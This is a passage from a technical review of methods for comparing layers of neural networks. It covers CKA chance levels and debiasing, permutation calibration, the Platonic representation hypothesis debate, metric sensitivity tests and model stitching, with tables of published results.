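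Khandait and Gerken merge at most eight layers, because the informative part of the product shrinks with every multiplication until rounding errors exceed it. Multiplying the centered Gram matrices directly and rescaling after each step could avoid the rounding errors, but the largest shared component would still come to dominate the product.

The method was tested on the ReSi benchmark, using networks trained from ten random seeds. The table shows how well similarity between two networks tracks differences in their accuracy or outputs, and higher scores are better. Distance correlation applies a formula like CKA's to distances between examples instead of inner products.

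| What similarity should track | Network | Ordinary CKA | Merged CKA | Merged distance correlation | Best earlier measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Outputs | BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Outputs | SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
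| Accuracy | ResNet-101 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | VGG11 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | VGG19 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Merging helped in five of the eight rows, with large gains over ordinary CKA for SmolLM2's outputs and BERT's accuracy. For the residual networks, it did worse than CKA applied only to the last layer. Khandait and Gerken also tried multiplying one layer's Markov matrix by itself, and this variant scored slightly above CKA on both (0.38 and 0.18).

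A harder test from Ding and colleagues measures how closely similarity tracks the performance of fine-tuned BERT models on unfamiliar sentences. Merged CKA reached a rank correlation of 0.41 on sentences with antonyms and 0.20 on sentences with numbers, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for ordinary CKA.

The gains are hard to separate from the choice of layers. For BERT, Khandait and Gerken merged five layers from across the network when testing accuracy, but only the last two when testing outputs. They conclude that a broad spread of layers works best for accuracy, yet for SmolLM2 they used layers 17, 21 and 24 of 24, all in the upper third. If they chose these sets by their scores on the same tests, some of the improvement is due to chance. Each correlation also rests on 45 pairs formed from only ten networks, so a lead of 0.58 over 0.57 is too small to be meaningful.

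The networks in each ReSi comparison had the same architecture and differed only in their random seeds. The formula accepts any number of layers from each network, but these results don't show how it behaves when the numbers differ. Merging five layers from one network and eight from the other would also amplify the largest component more in the network with eight.

### Choosing between the methods

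| Method | Keeps layer order | Allows skipped layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate best matches | No | Yes | A layer map for each direction |
| Multi-level optimal transport | Not required | No | A weighted layer map and a score |
| CLAFusion's alignment | Yes | Yes, in the deeper network | A one-to-one layer map and a total cost |
| Warping with a depth penalty | Yes | Yes, in the final pairs | A one-to-one layer map |
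| Paths | Yes | Doesn't pair layers | Curves for each network |
| Merged layers | Only as the order of multiplication | Yes, by the researcher's choice | A score |

Order-preserving alignment with skipped layers is the safest choice when one network may contain redundant layers, because it can leave them unmatched. Transport is more suitable when each layer may correspond to a mixture of layers in the other network and there is reason to think all the layers matter equally. Neither assumption follows from the similarity scores, so it helps to run both methods and see which matches they share.

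Researchers can test an alignment method on a padded copy of a network because they know which layers should match. Dang Nguyen and colleagues create such copies when they equalize the depths of two networks. They insert a layer whose weights form an identity matrix. Since ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, the new layer exactly repeats the activations of the one before it. Inserting many of these layers at one point and none elsewhere would show whether an alignment method finds the original layers or spreads its matches evenly over the copies.

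## Scores inflated by width, small samples and searching over layers

Every method for matching layers starts from a table of similarity scores. Ordinary CKA rarely gives unrelated layers a score of zero. Two unrelated wide layers can score above 0.7 on a few thousand examples, and this chance level can differ from one pair of layers to the next. Reporting the highest score in the table adds another error, which grows with the number of layers.

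### What unrelated layers score

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal entry of the Gram matrix XXᵀ is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products with mean 0 and variance 1, so it averages 0 and its square averages d. The same is true of YYᵀ. If we ignore the small effect of centering, we can calculate linear CKA in three steps.

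1. The squared entries of either matrix add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d off it, or nd(n + d) in total. This is the denominator of CKA.
2. The numerator adds up the products of matching entries. The diagonal contributes about nd², and the off-diagonal products cancel on average.
3. Dividing gives a chance level of d/(n + d).

With 4,096 features and 1,024 examples, two layers of noise score about 0.8. Lowering that chance score to 0.05 would take about 78,000 examples.

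Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an older approximation that also covers unequal widths:

√( d₁/(n + 1 + d₁) × d₂/(n + 1 + d₂) )

CKA's chance level is 0.73 for the two language models with 4,096 and 8,192 features, compared on 2,000 texts. It rises with the width of both layers, whereas CCA's chance level depends only on the width of the wider one.

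Mutual k-NN has a much lower chance level. If two layers are unrelated, each text's two neighbour lists are independent random choices of k texts from the other n − 1. The lists share k²/(n − 1) texts on average, so the expected score, which is the shared fraction of the k neighbours, is k/(n − 1). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this result. With ten neighbours and 1,024 texts, the chance level is about 0.01. It doesn't depend on the layers' width, and researchers can keep k the same for every network they compare.

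### Effective dimension matters more than width

Real activations are not independent noise, so the number of columns overstates the problem. One can find the chance level for a real pair of layers by shuffling the rows of one layer, which breaks the link between the two but leaves each layer's own structure intact. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all such shuffles:

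√(PR_X × PR_Y) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) is a count of the directions that hold a substantial share of a layer's variance. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, then PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). It equals 50 when 50 directions share the variance equally and is close to 1 when one direction holds nearly all of it.

The formula follows from what a shuffle does to a centered Gram matrix. Diagonal entries stay on the diagonal, so the diagonal entries of K are always multiplied by diagonal entries of L, and these products sum on average to tr(K)tr(L)/n. The rows of a centered matrix sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries sum to −tr(K) in K and −tr(L) in L. After shuffling, their products contribute tr(K)tr(L)/(n(n − 1)) on average. The two contributions sum to tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1), and dividing by the norms of K and L expresses the result in terms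 of the two participation ratios.

For 4,096 columns of noise and 1,024 examples, the participation ratio is about 819 and the chance level is again 0.8. Chance inflates CKA least when a few components dominate, as they do in the layers of a network with block structure. A layer with half its variance in one direction and the rest spread over 50 others has a participation ratio of only 3.9, so the chance level is 0.004. The scores of 0.98 inside such a block are therefore not a small-sample effect.

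Effective dimension changes from layer to layer, even in a language model whose layers all have the same width. A best-match search with ordinary CKA is therefore biased towards layers whose variance is spread over many directions.

Chance also distorts the scores of layers that are related. Gröger and colleagues construct two layers that share part of their signal, with a true CKA of ρ², and prove that the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider with the number of examples fixed. In very wide layers of this kind, all examples are nearly the same distance apart, so the two Gram matrices look alike whatever they encode. Extending the calculation above to this case gives a score of about

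(d + nρ²) / (n + d)

With 4,096 features and 1,024 examples, a pair with a true CKA of 0.25 scores 0.85, while an unrelated pair scores 0.80. Almost the whole range of true similarities therefore falls between scores of 0.80 and 1. Subtracting the chance score and dividing by the difference between the maximum score and the chance score recovers the true value, since (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

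Murphy and colleagues show that ordinary CKA can be misleadingly high on real recordings. They compared two convolutional networks with brain scans of three people who viewed 720 images, and with magnetic recordings of brain activity for 1,854 images. CKA was almost as high after they shuffled the brain data so that each image's network activations were paired with the brain response to a different image. It also rose over the layers of both networks with or without shuffling, so someone looking for the layer that best matched a brain region would have found one even in the shuffled data.

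The regions also differed in size, with an average of 997 recorded points per person in the primary visual cortex and 112 in the left fusiform face area. By the approximation above, noise with 997 points would score about twice as high against the same network layer as noise with 112.

### Leaving out the diagonal

The inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each example is compared with itself. Every layer finds an example similar to itself, so these entries agree between any two layers. An unbiased estimator of HSIC, published by Song and colleagues in 2012, sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centering to match. Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of ones. Then

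HSIC₁ = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 × **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The first term sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The other two use each matrix's total and row sums to replace the usual centering, which would mix the diagonal entries back into the rest. Replacing ordinary HSIC with HSIC₁ in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can be negative.

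The effect is largest in the earlier example with four photographs, because the diagonal makes up a quarter of such a small table. Layers X and Y respond mainly to the subject of the photograph, while Z responds mainly to the place.

| Comparison | Ordinary CKA | Average over all shuffles | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| X with Z | 0.01 | 0.41 | −0.66 |

X and Z agree much less than they would if the photographs were paired at random. The negative debiased score reflects this, whereas ordinary CKA makes them look merely unrelated. For these layers, the debiased scores equal those from the Pearson version of RSA, which also leaves out the diagonal. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA was the only measure of overall geometry whose chance level stayed near zero at every width.

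Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with others that had 10 to 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout. By their approximation, ordinary CKA should climb from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. On the brain scans, debiased CKA was zero when the data were shuffled and slightly positive when they were in the correct order. It also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual regions resemble early network layers and later regions resemble later ones. Ordinary CKA had hidden this pattern. For the magnetic recordings, debiased CKA showed no similarity, which could mean that there was none or that the recordings were too noisy to show it.

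The HSIC estimate is unbiased, but debiased CKA divides one such estimate by the square root of the product of two others, which introduces a bias, usually a small one. This doesn't matter for unrelated layers, because shuffling one layer's examples leaves the denominator unchanged. Shi and colleagues show that debiased CKA, whenever it is defined, averages exactly zero over shuffles, with a typical deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.0014 for 1,024 examples.

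### CKA in small batches

The unbiased estimator also reduces the memory needed for large datasets. A Gram matrix for 256 examples takes only a quarter of a megabyte, so Nguyen and colleagues split the data into batches of that size for their work on wide and deep networks. They average HSIC₁ over the batches for X with Y, X with itself and Y with itself, then divide the first average by the square root of the product of the other two.

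Averaging over batches would not work with ordinary HSIC. The chance level for a batch of 256 examples is 0.94 when the layers have 4,096 independent features, and averaging more batches would not reduce it. HSIC₁ has the same expected value for any batch size, so the average converges to the result for the whole dataset.

A single pass through the test set compares each example only with others in the same batch. Nguyen and colleagues made ten passes with new batches each time, which for 10,000 images covers at most about a quarter of all possible pairs. The block structure in their similarity matrices can't come from the inflation described here, because they used the unbiased estimator throughout.

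### When only some neurons are recorded

Small samples of examples inflate ordinary CKA, while small samples of neurons lower debiased CKA. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) trace the downward bias to the denominator. The numerator compares two different samples of neurons, so chance patterns in one are not matched in the other. The denominator compares each sample with itself, so its chance patterns count as real structure, which makes the denominator too large and the score too small.

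If one samples Q neurons from each layer and γ is the participation ratio of the complete representation, debiased CKA comes out at roughly the true value multiplied by

1 / √( (1 + (γ_X − 1)/Q_X) × (1 + (γ_Y − 1)/Q_Y) )

Chun and colleagues checked this on simulated populations that encode exactly the same information, so their true CKA is 1. With 300 dimensions and 200 neurons from each population, the formula predicts a score of 0.40. Their own estimator, which also leaves out every term that pairs a neuron with itself, gave a value near 1.

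In artificial networks, this error arises only when researchers sample neurons to save computation, but it can change which layers match. If they keep 200 neurons from every layer, a layer with 20 effective dimensions lowers the score by about 4 percent from its side of the comparison, and one with 300 lowers it by 37 percent. The search therefore favours layers of low dimension, the reverse of the tendency in ordinary CKA.

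Correcting for the sampling of neurons can inflate similarity scores when every neuron is recorded. When Gröger and colleagues tried the estimator that makes this correction on simulated layers with a weak shared signal, its score stayed near the maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. A plausible reason is that the estimator treats variation unique to a single neuron as sampling noise. That suits a brain recording, which captures only some of the neurons, but in a fully recorded layer this variation is part of the representation.

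### Searching over all pairs of layers

Many studies report the highest score in the layer-by-layer similarity matrix. The maximum of many noisy scores tends to exceed their average even if the networks have nothing in common, and deeper networks produce more scores. Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on this inflation.

1. Let M = L_A × L_B be the number of layer pairs. Assume that each chance score has mean μ and that the probability of exceeding μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. Scores confined to a fixed range always satisfy this for some σ.
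2. The maximum exceeds μ by t only if at least one of the M scores does. The probability of this is at most M × exp(−t²/2σ²), because the probability that any of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. The layers need not be independent.
3. This bound falls below 1 only when t is greater than σ√(2 ln M). Integrating it beyond that point adds a small remainder, so the expected maximum is at most μ + σ√(2 ln M) + σ/√(2 ln M).

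The inflation therefore grows no faster than √(log(L_A L_B)), which is very slow.

| Networks compared | Layer pairs | Upper bound on the inflation | Expected inflation for independent normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 by 12 layers | 144 | 3.5σ | 2.6σ |
| 32 by 80 layers | 2,560 | 4.2σ | 3.5σ |

Comparing almost 18 times as many layer pairs raises the bound by about a fifth. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is usually smaller than it would be if the scores were independent.

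The size of this effect depends on σ. With 1,024 examples, debiased CKA has a σ of 0.0014 under shuffling, so searching 2,560 pairs would raise the highest score expected by chance to about 0.005 if the scores were independent and normal. With 100 examples, it would reach 0.05. For mutual k-NN with ten neighbours and 1,024 examples, the search would raise the chance level from 0.010 to about 0.013. The effect of the search alone is tiny in any study with a thousand examples or more. It becomes serious for ordinary CKA because chance levels differ between layers, and a deeper network, which is usually also wider, is more likely to contain a layer with a high chance level.

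### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems at once with a permutation test applied to the whole procedure.

1. Compute the similarity matrix of the two networks and record its maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the examples of one network, using the same permutation for all of its layers. Each text's activations in the first network now face those of a random text in the second.
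3. Recompute the whole matrix and record its maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, at least 200 times.
5. Sort the shuffled maxima together with T, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

The last step applies the same rescaling that recovered 0.25 from 0.85, but subtracts a high chance value instead of the average chance value. A perfect score stays at 1. The p-value is the share of the 201 maxima, including T itself, that are at least as large as T.

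Using one permutation for all layers preserves the relations between layers within each network. If thirty layers of a deep network are nearly identical, they stay nearly identical after the shuffle and together contribute about as much to the maximum as a single layer would. Shuffling each layer separately would create thirty separate chances of a high score and set the threshold too high.

Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum corrected score is simpler but still inflates the result. With a 5 percent threshold, about 7 of 144 unrelated pairs would exceed their thresholds by chance, as would about 128 of 2,560, so the maximum would almost always be positive. In a simulation with up to 128 layers of pure noise in each network, Gröger and colleagues found that maxima corrected this way still rose with depth, while those from the full procedure stayed level.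 The full procedure also works for other summaries, such as the average of the best score in each row, if one recomputes the summary after every shuffle.

Shuffling adds a modest amount of computation for measures built on comparisons between examples. It only reorders the rows and columns of a Gram matrix, so the same matrix can be reused. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles of linear CKA take 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card. At that rate, 2,560 pairs take under a minute. But CCA and Procrustes distance need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

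Gröger and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. First, it assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that any pairing of them would be equally likely under the null hypothesis. Tokens from the same sentence violate this assumption, as do several photographs of the same object, so with such data one has to shuffle within groups or shuffle whole groups. Second, calibration provides a zero point but no true scale. A calibrated score of 0.25 is above chance, but there is no external standard for judging whether it is large.

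A score above chance also shows little. It rejects the null hypothesis that the two networks are unrelated, which is rarely true of two networks given the same texts. Showing that their layers match in order requires a separate test of the diagonal of the layer-by-layer similarity matrix.

### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

These corrections bear on a prominent claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Part of their evidence was that the better a language model predicted text, the more its representations of captions resembled a vision model's representations of the matching pictures. For each pair of models they reported the highest similarity score over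 all layer pairs, and the more capable language models also tended to be wider and deeper.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibration. They used 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models, for 204 model pairs. For each index, they measured how strongly the similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Index | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
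|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in mutual k-NN remained, while the trends in the global measures weakened or vanished. Comparing video models with language models gave a similar contrast, though only the larger video models showed a clear trend in mutual k-NN. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning they increasingly agree on which inputs are close together. This claim is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it.

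All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance under both CKA and mutual k-NN, and only the growth of similarity with capability is in dispute. The correlation of 0.45 suggests some trend, but the 204 pairs share only 12 language models, so it rests on far fewer than 204 independent observations.

Gröger and colleagues add that inputs have similar neighbours across models, but not at similar distances. Their evidence is that RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth scored near 1 before calibration and near 0 after. With so small a bandwidth, the index may not compare distances at all, so this result is weak evidence that local distances differ.

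### Replies to the retest

Two papers from late 2026 dispute the conclusion that convergence is only local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the retest changed two things at once, because mutual k-NN is local and records only which examples are related, while CKA is global and depends on distances. To separate these, the paper adds a measure that is global but ignores the size of distances. It connects each model's examples with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them all, and counts the links that two models share. This overlap kept its trend with capability after calibration. The trend weakened when linked examples also had to be at similar distances, and it became flatter as that requirement was made stricter.

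Shi and colleagues doubt that the spanning tree is a global measure. The tree always links each example to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of all shared links, so the overlap mostly measures the same thing as mutual k-NN with k = 1. The remaining links agreed more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

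Their main objection is that calibration takes its threshold from the highest score in each shuffled matrix. With ordinary CKA, that score tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that produced the observed maximum. Suppose the best match in a small model scores 0.30, and the highest chance level among its layer pairs is 0.20. In a larger model, the best match scores 0.35, but another pair of layers has a chance level of 0.33. Calibration turns 0.30 into 0.125 and 0.35 into 0.03. The larger model appears less similar, although its best match scores higher before calibration and the chance level of the matched layers may not have changed.

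Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA with a vision model, averaged over the 17 vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level among the layer pairs. This level grew at least as fast as the score in the three families where the trend disappeared, shrank or reversed, but more slowly than the score in Pythia, where the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in every family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right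 to me. But the families contain few models, and LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

Calibrating each pair before taking the maximum did not help either. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would then keep its sign, but it reversed to −0.88. A better option is an index with the same chance level for every pair of layers, such as mutual k-NN or debiased CKA. Calibration changed their trends by at most 0.06 in all four families. This conflicts with the retest by Gröger and colleagues, where the correlation for debiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues measured trends within families, while Gröger and colleagues measured them across all the models, but this doesn't obviously explain why subtracting a threshold that should be close to zero had such a large effect.

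Mutual k-NN has weaknesses that calibration doesn't address. One is that its trend can depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before scaling each activation vector to length 1. With that preparation, Shi and colleagues found a trend of 0.84 at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models. When they scaled the vectors without limiting extreme values, the trend reversed to −0.92, and the trend for CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00.

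The score also depends on the number of examples. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that mutual k-NN between vision and language models drops sharply on large evaluation sets and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues measured the drop on nested sets of captioned photographs, using ten neighbours throughout.

| Photographs | Median mutual k-NN | Chance level | Ratio |
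|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 2.3 |
| 16,384 | 0.0085 | 0.0006 | 14 |

The score fell to less than a tenth of what it had been, but it rose from about twice the chance level to 14 times that level. It fell partly because the test became stricter. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 4 percent of 256 photographs but the closest 0.06 percent of 16,384, so two models have to agree on much finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of photographs, n, the scores stayed nearly constant. Results with 10 and 100 neighbours differed by no more than 4 percent at the same ratio of k to n. Mutual k-NN scores from studies with different numbers of examples are therefore comparable only if k is the same fraction of n.

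## Whether a high score means that two layers do the same work

Two layers have similar geometry if they arrange the same examples in similar ways, and similar function if the rest of a network could use them for the same tasks. The indexes described so far measure geometry, but researchers often draw conclusions about function from them. Such conclusions are safe when linear CKA is exactly 1, because every linear readout of one layer then has an equivalent in the other. A score just below 1 does not guarantee that equivalence.

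In the example of the four photographs, layers X and Y had a CKA of 0.99 although only X encodes the time of day. CKA can also be low when two layers encode the same things. X has features 3a and b, and a layer W with features a and 3b encodes the same two properties at different strengths. An invertible linear map turns one into the other, yet their CKA is 18/82, or 0.22. *Contravariance Theory* gives a family of layers related in this way, with a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1), which falls towards zero as M grows. X and W have the same score as the case M = 9.

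### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues judge an index by whether it reacts to changes that alter what a layer can be used for (sensitivity) and ignores changes that don't (specificity).

The first specificity test used five pairs of BERT-base models pretrained from different random weights. Such models behave much alike, so their corresponding layers should be close. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better: the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of the same model. Under Procrustes distance, corresponding layers were closer than two layers of the same model only when those two were four or five places apart.

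To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on what was left to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then found how much they had to delete before the damaged layer was further from the original than two models with different starting weights typically are from each other. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where the probe's accuracy was 80 percent before any deletion and guessing would give 50 percent.

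| Index | Components deleted before the distance passes the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA passed its threshold, only about 23 of the 768 components remained, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The threshold differs between indexes, but this doesn't explain why PWCCA passed its threshold sooner, because PWCCA gives large distances between models with different starting weights, which makes its threshold harder to reach.

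The order reflects how much small components count in each index. The correlations behind PWCCA don't depend on a component's size, while the largest few components dominate CKA. Procrustes distance is in between because it compares singular values, whereas CKA compares their squares.

To avoid relying on intuition, Ding and colleagues next collected sets of layers and used the layer in each set with the best accuracy on some task as the reference. They then computed the rank correlation between each layer's distance from the reference and how far its accuracy fell below the reference's.

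| What varies between the layers | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and depth | Matching questions with answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting weights and depth | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
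| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance because it always performed nearly as well as the best measure. Its average, 0.58, is only slightly higher than the 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On image networks, CKA and Procrustes distance averaged 0.31 and 0.30, and neither tracked accuracy on corrupted images.

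The fourth row also casts doubt on the first specificity test. The row compares 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. Their accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from zero to nearly 60 percent, so changing the seed can change what a network does. PWCCA, which is highly sensitive to the seed, tracked these differences in accuracy best.

These correlations count two layers with the same accuracy as functionally identical, even if their probes make mistakes on different sentences. All the layers in each comparison come from one architecture, so the high scores in the first two rows show only that distances correlate with depth within BERT. They don't show that a layer's closest match in a network with twice as many layers would be the correct one.

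### Changing CKA without changing the classifier

CKA can also fall when nothing useful has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a layer's activations, left a subset S of the examples in place, and moved all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

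ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

Here ρ is the share of examples in S, x is an example's centered activation vector, and PR is the layer's participation ratio, or effective dimension. The direction of the move doesn't matter. When the distance is large, the copy's Gram matrix depends almost entirely on which examples moved, and the formula gives the cosine between that matrix and the original Gram matrix.

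The subset can be a single example, since moving everything else has the same effect after centering as moving that one example the opposite way. With 10,000 images, a participation ratio of 20 and an image of typical activation length, CKA approaches about 0.0004 as the image moves farther away. By my calculation, moving the image by 47 times the typical length, in a direction the layer hardly uses, lowers CKA to about 0.7. Distances this large occur in practice, as with the dominant images that cause block structure.

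Davari and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted linear boundaries between the ten classes, which classified about 91 percent of 10,000 images correctly. They then moved one class away without crossing any boundary. CKA with the original layer quickly dropped towards zero, although the same linear classifier sorted more than 90 percent of the images correctly in both versions. Moving a single image also made CKA fall sharply, but only at much larger distances.

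In another experiment, researchers manipulated the whole matrix of CKA scores between a trained network's layers. They continued training the network to bring these scores closer to a chosen target while keeping its original outputs.

| Target for linear CKA | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
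| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

Other targets included pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The resulting matrices closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. Davari and colleagues also trained ResNet-34 networks of two, four and five times the standard width to reproduce the matrix of a standard network. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared, while accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. In a network trained to make all its layers similar, part of one class had moved far away from the rest. This is the change that the theorem describes, and the network was not explicitly trained to produce it.

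These experiments show that a network's outputs do not determine its CKA matrix. They are weaker evidence about individual layers, because although Davari and colleagues held the outputs nearly constant, the extra training may have changed what each hidden layer contributes, and the new scores may partly reflect that change. Davari and colleagues also note that many applications may never involve such transformations, and that they do not aim to discredit CKA. They recommend using several measures and being most cautious with models whose training procedure is unknown, such as those downloaded from the internet.

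Unlike layers can score high even without manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared the early layers of a network trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, a network that had memorized random labels, and an untrained network. These layers had high CKA scores across networks, even though their filters looked completely different and they differed in usefulness when tested with linear probes. This fits the earlier observation that much of the geometry of first layers comes from the images.

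### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests function directly. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and it has three steps.

1. Run an example through the first i layers of one network, the source.
2. Convert the activations with a small map, usually a linear map plus a constant.
3. Feed the result into the layers after layer j of another network, the receiver, and compare the combined network's accuracy with the receiver's own.

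The original layers stay frozen, so training changes only the map. The map can convert between widths. In a convolutional network, it applies the same conversion at every position, after resizing the feature maps if necessary. The layer indices i and j can differ, so stitching can compare any layer with any other.

Stitching can also succeed when the two layers are at very different stages of processing, because the receiver's remaining layers can reach the right answer from activations unlike those they normally receive. If the source layer already separates cats from dogs, the map only needs to convert its activations for cat images into any pattern that the receiver will classify as a cat.

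Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, show how badly this can distort a comparison. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, and compared two ways of fitting the map. Task loss matching trains the map to make the combined network classify correctly. Direct matching ignores the labels and uses least squares to bring the converted activations as close as possible to the receiver's own for the same images. Direct matching gives two scores, the error left after fitting and the combined network's accuracy.

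The table shows how often each method's best match for a layer was the same layer, for searches within one network, or the layer in the same position, for searches in another network.

| Method | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet-18, other network | Transformer, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
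| Direct matching, remaining error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Within a Transformer, task loss matching rated another layer as a better match for a given layer than the layer itself in three out of four cases. In one ResNet-18, feeding the output of block 8, the last block, back into the network just after block 1 gave a relative accuracy of 1.00 after rounding. Feeding the output of block 1 into the network just after block 8 gave 0.40.

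Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the trained map produced activations unlike any that the receiver normally gets. To check, they trained a detector for each receiving layer to tell normal activations from abnormal ones. A score of 0.5 means that the detector can't distinguish converted activations from normal ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The map from block 8 to block 1 scored 1.00, and most maps between distant layers also scored near 1. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the converted activations looked normal. Task loss matching is still useful for negative results. If even a map trained on the labels can't make the combination work, the source layer probably lacks something that the receiver needs, at least in a form that such a simple map can extract.

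They also repeated the sensitivity and specificity tests on ResNets and vision Transformers, each trained on three image datasets. The table gives the range of rank correlations with probe accuracy over these six cases.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 0.75 to 0.91 | about 0 to 0.98 |
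| Linear CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
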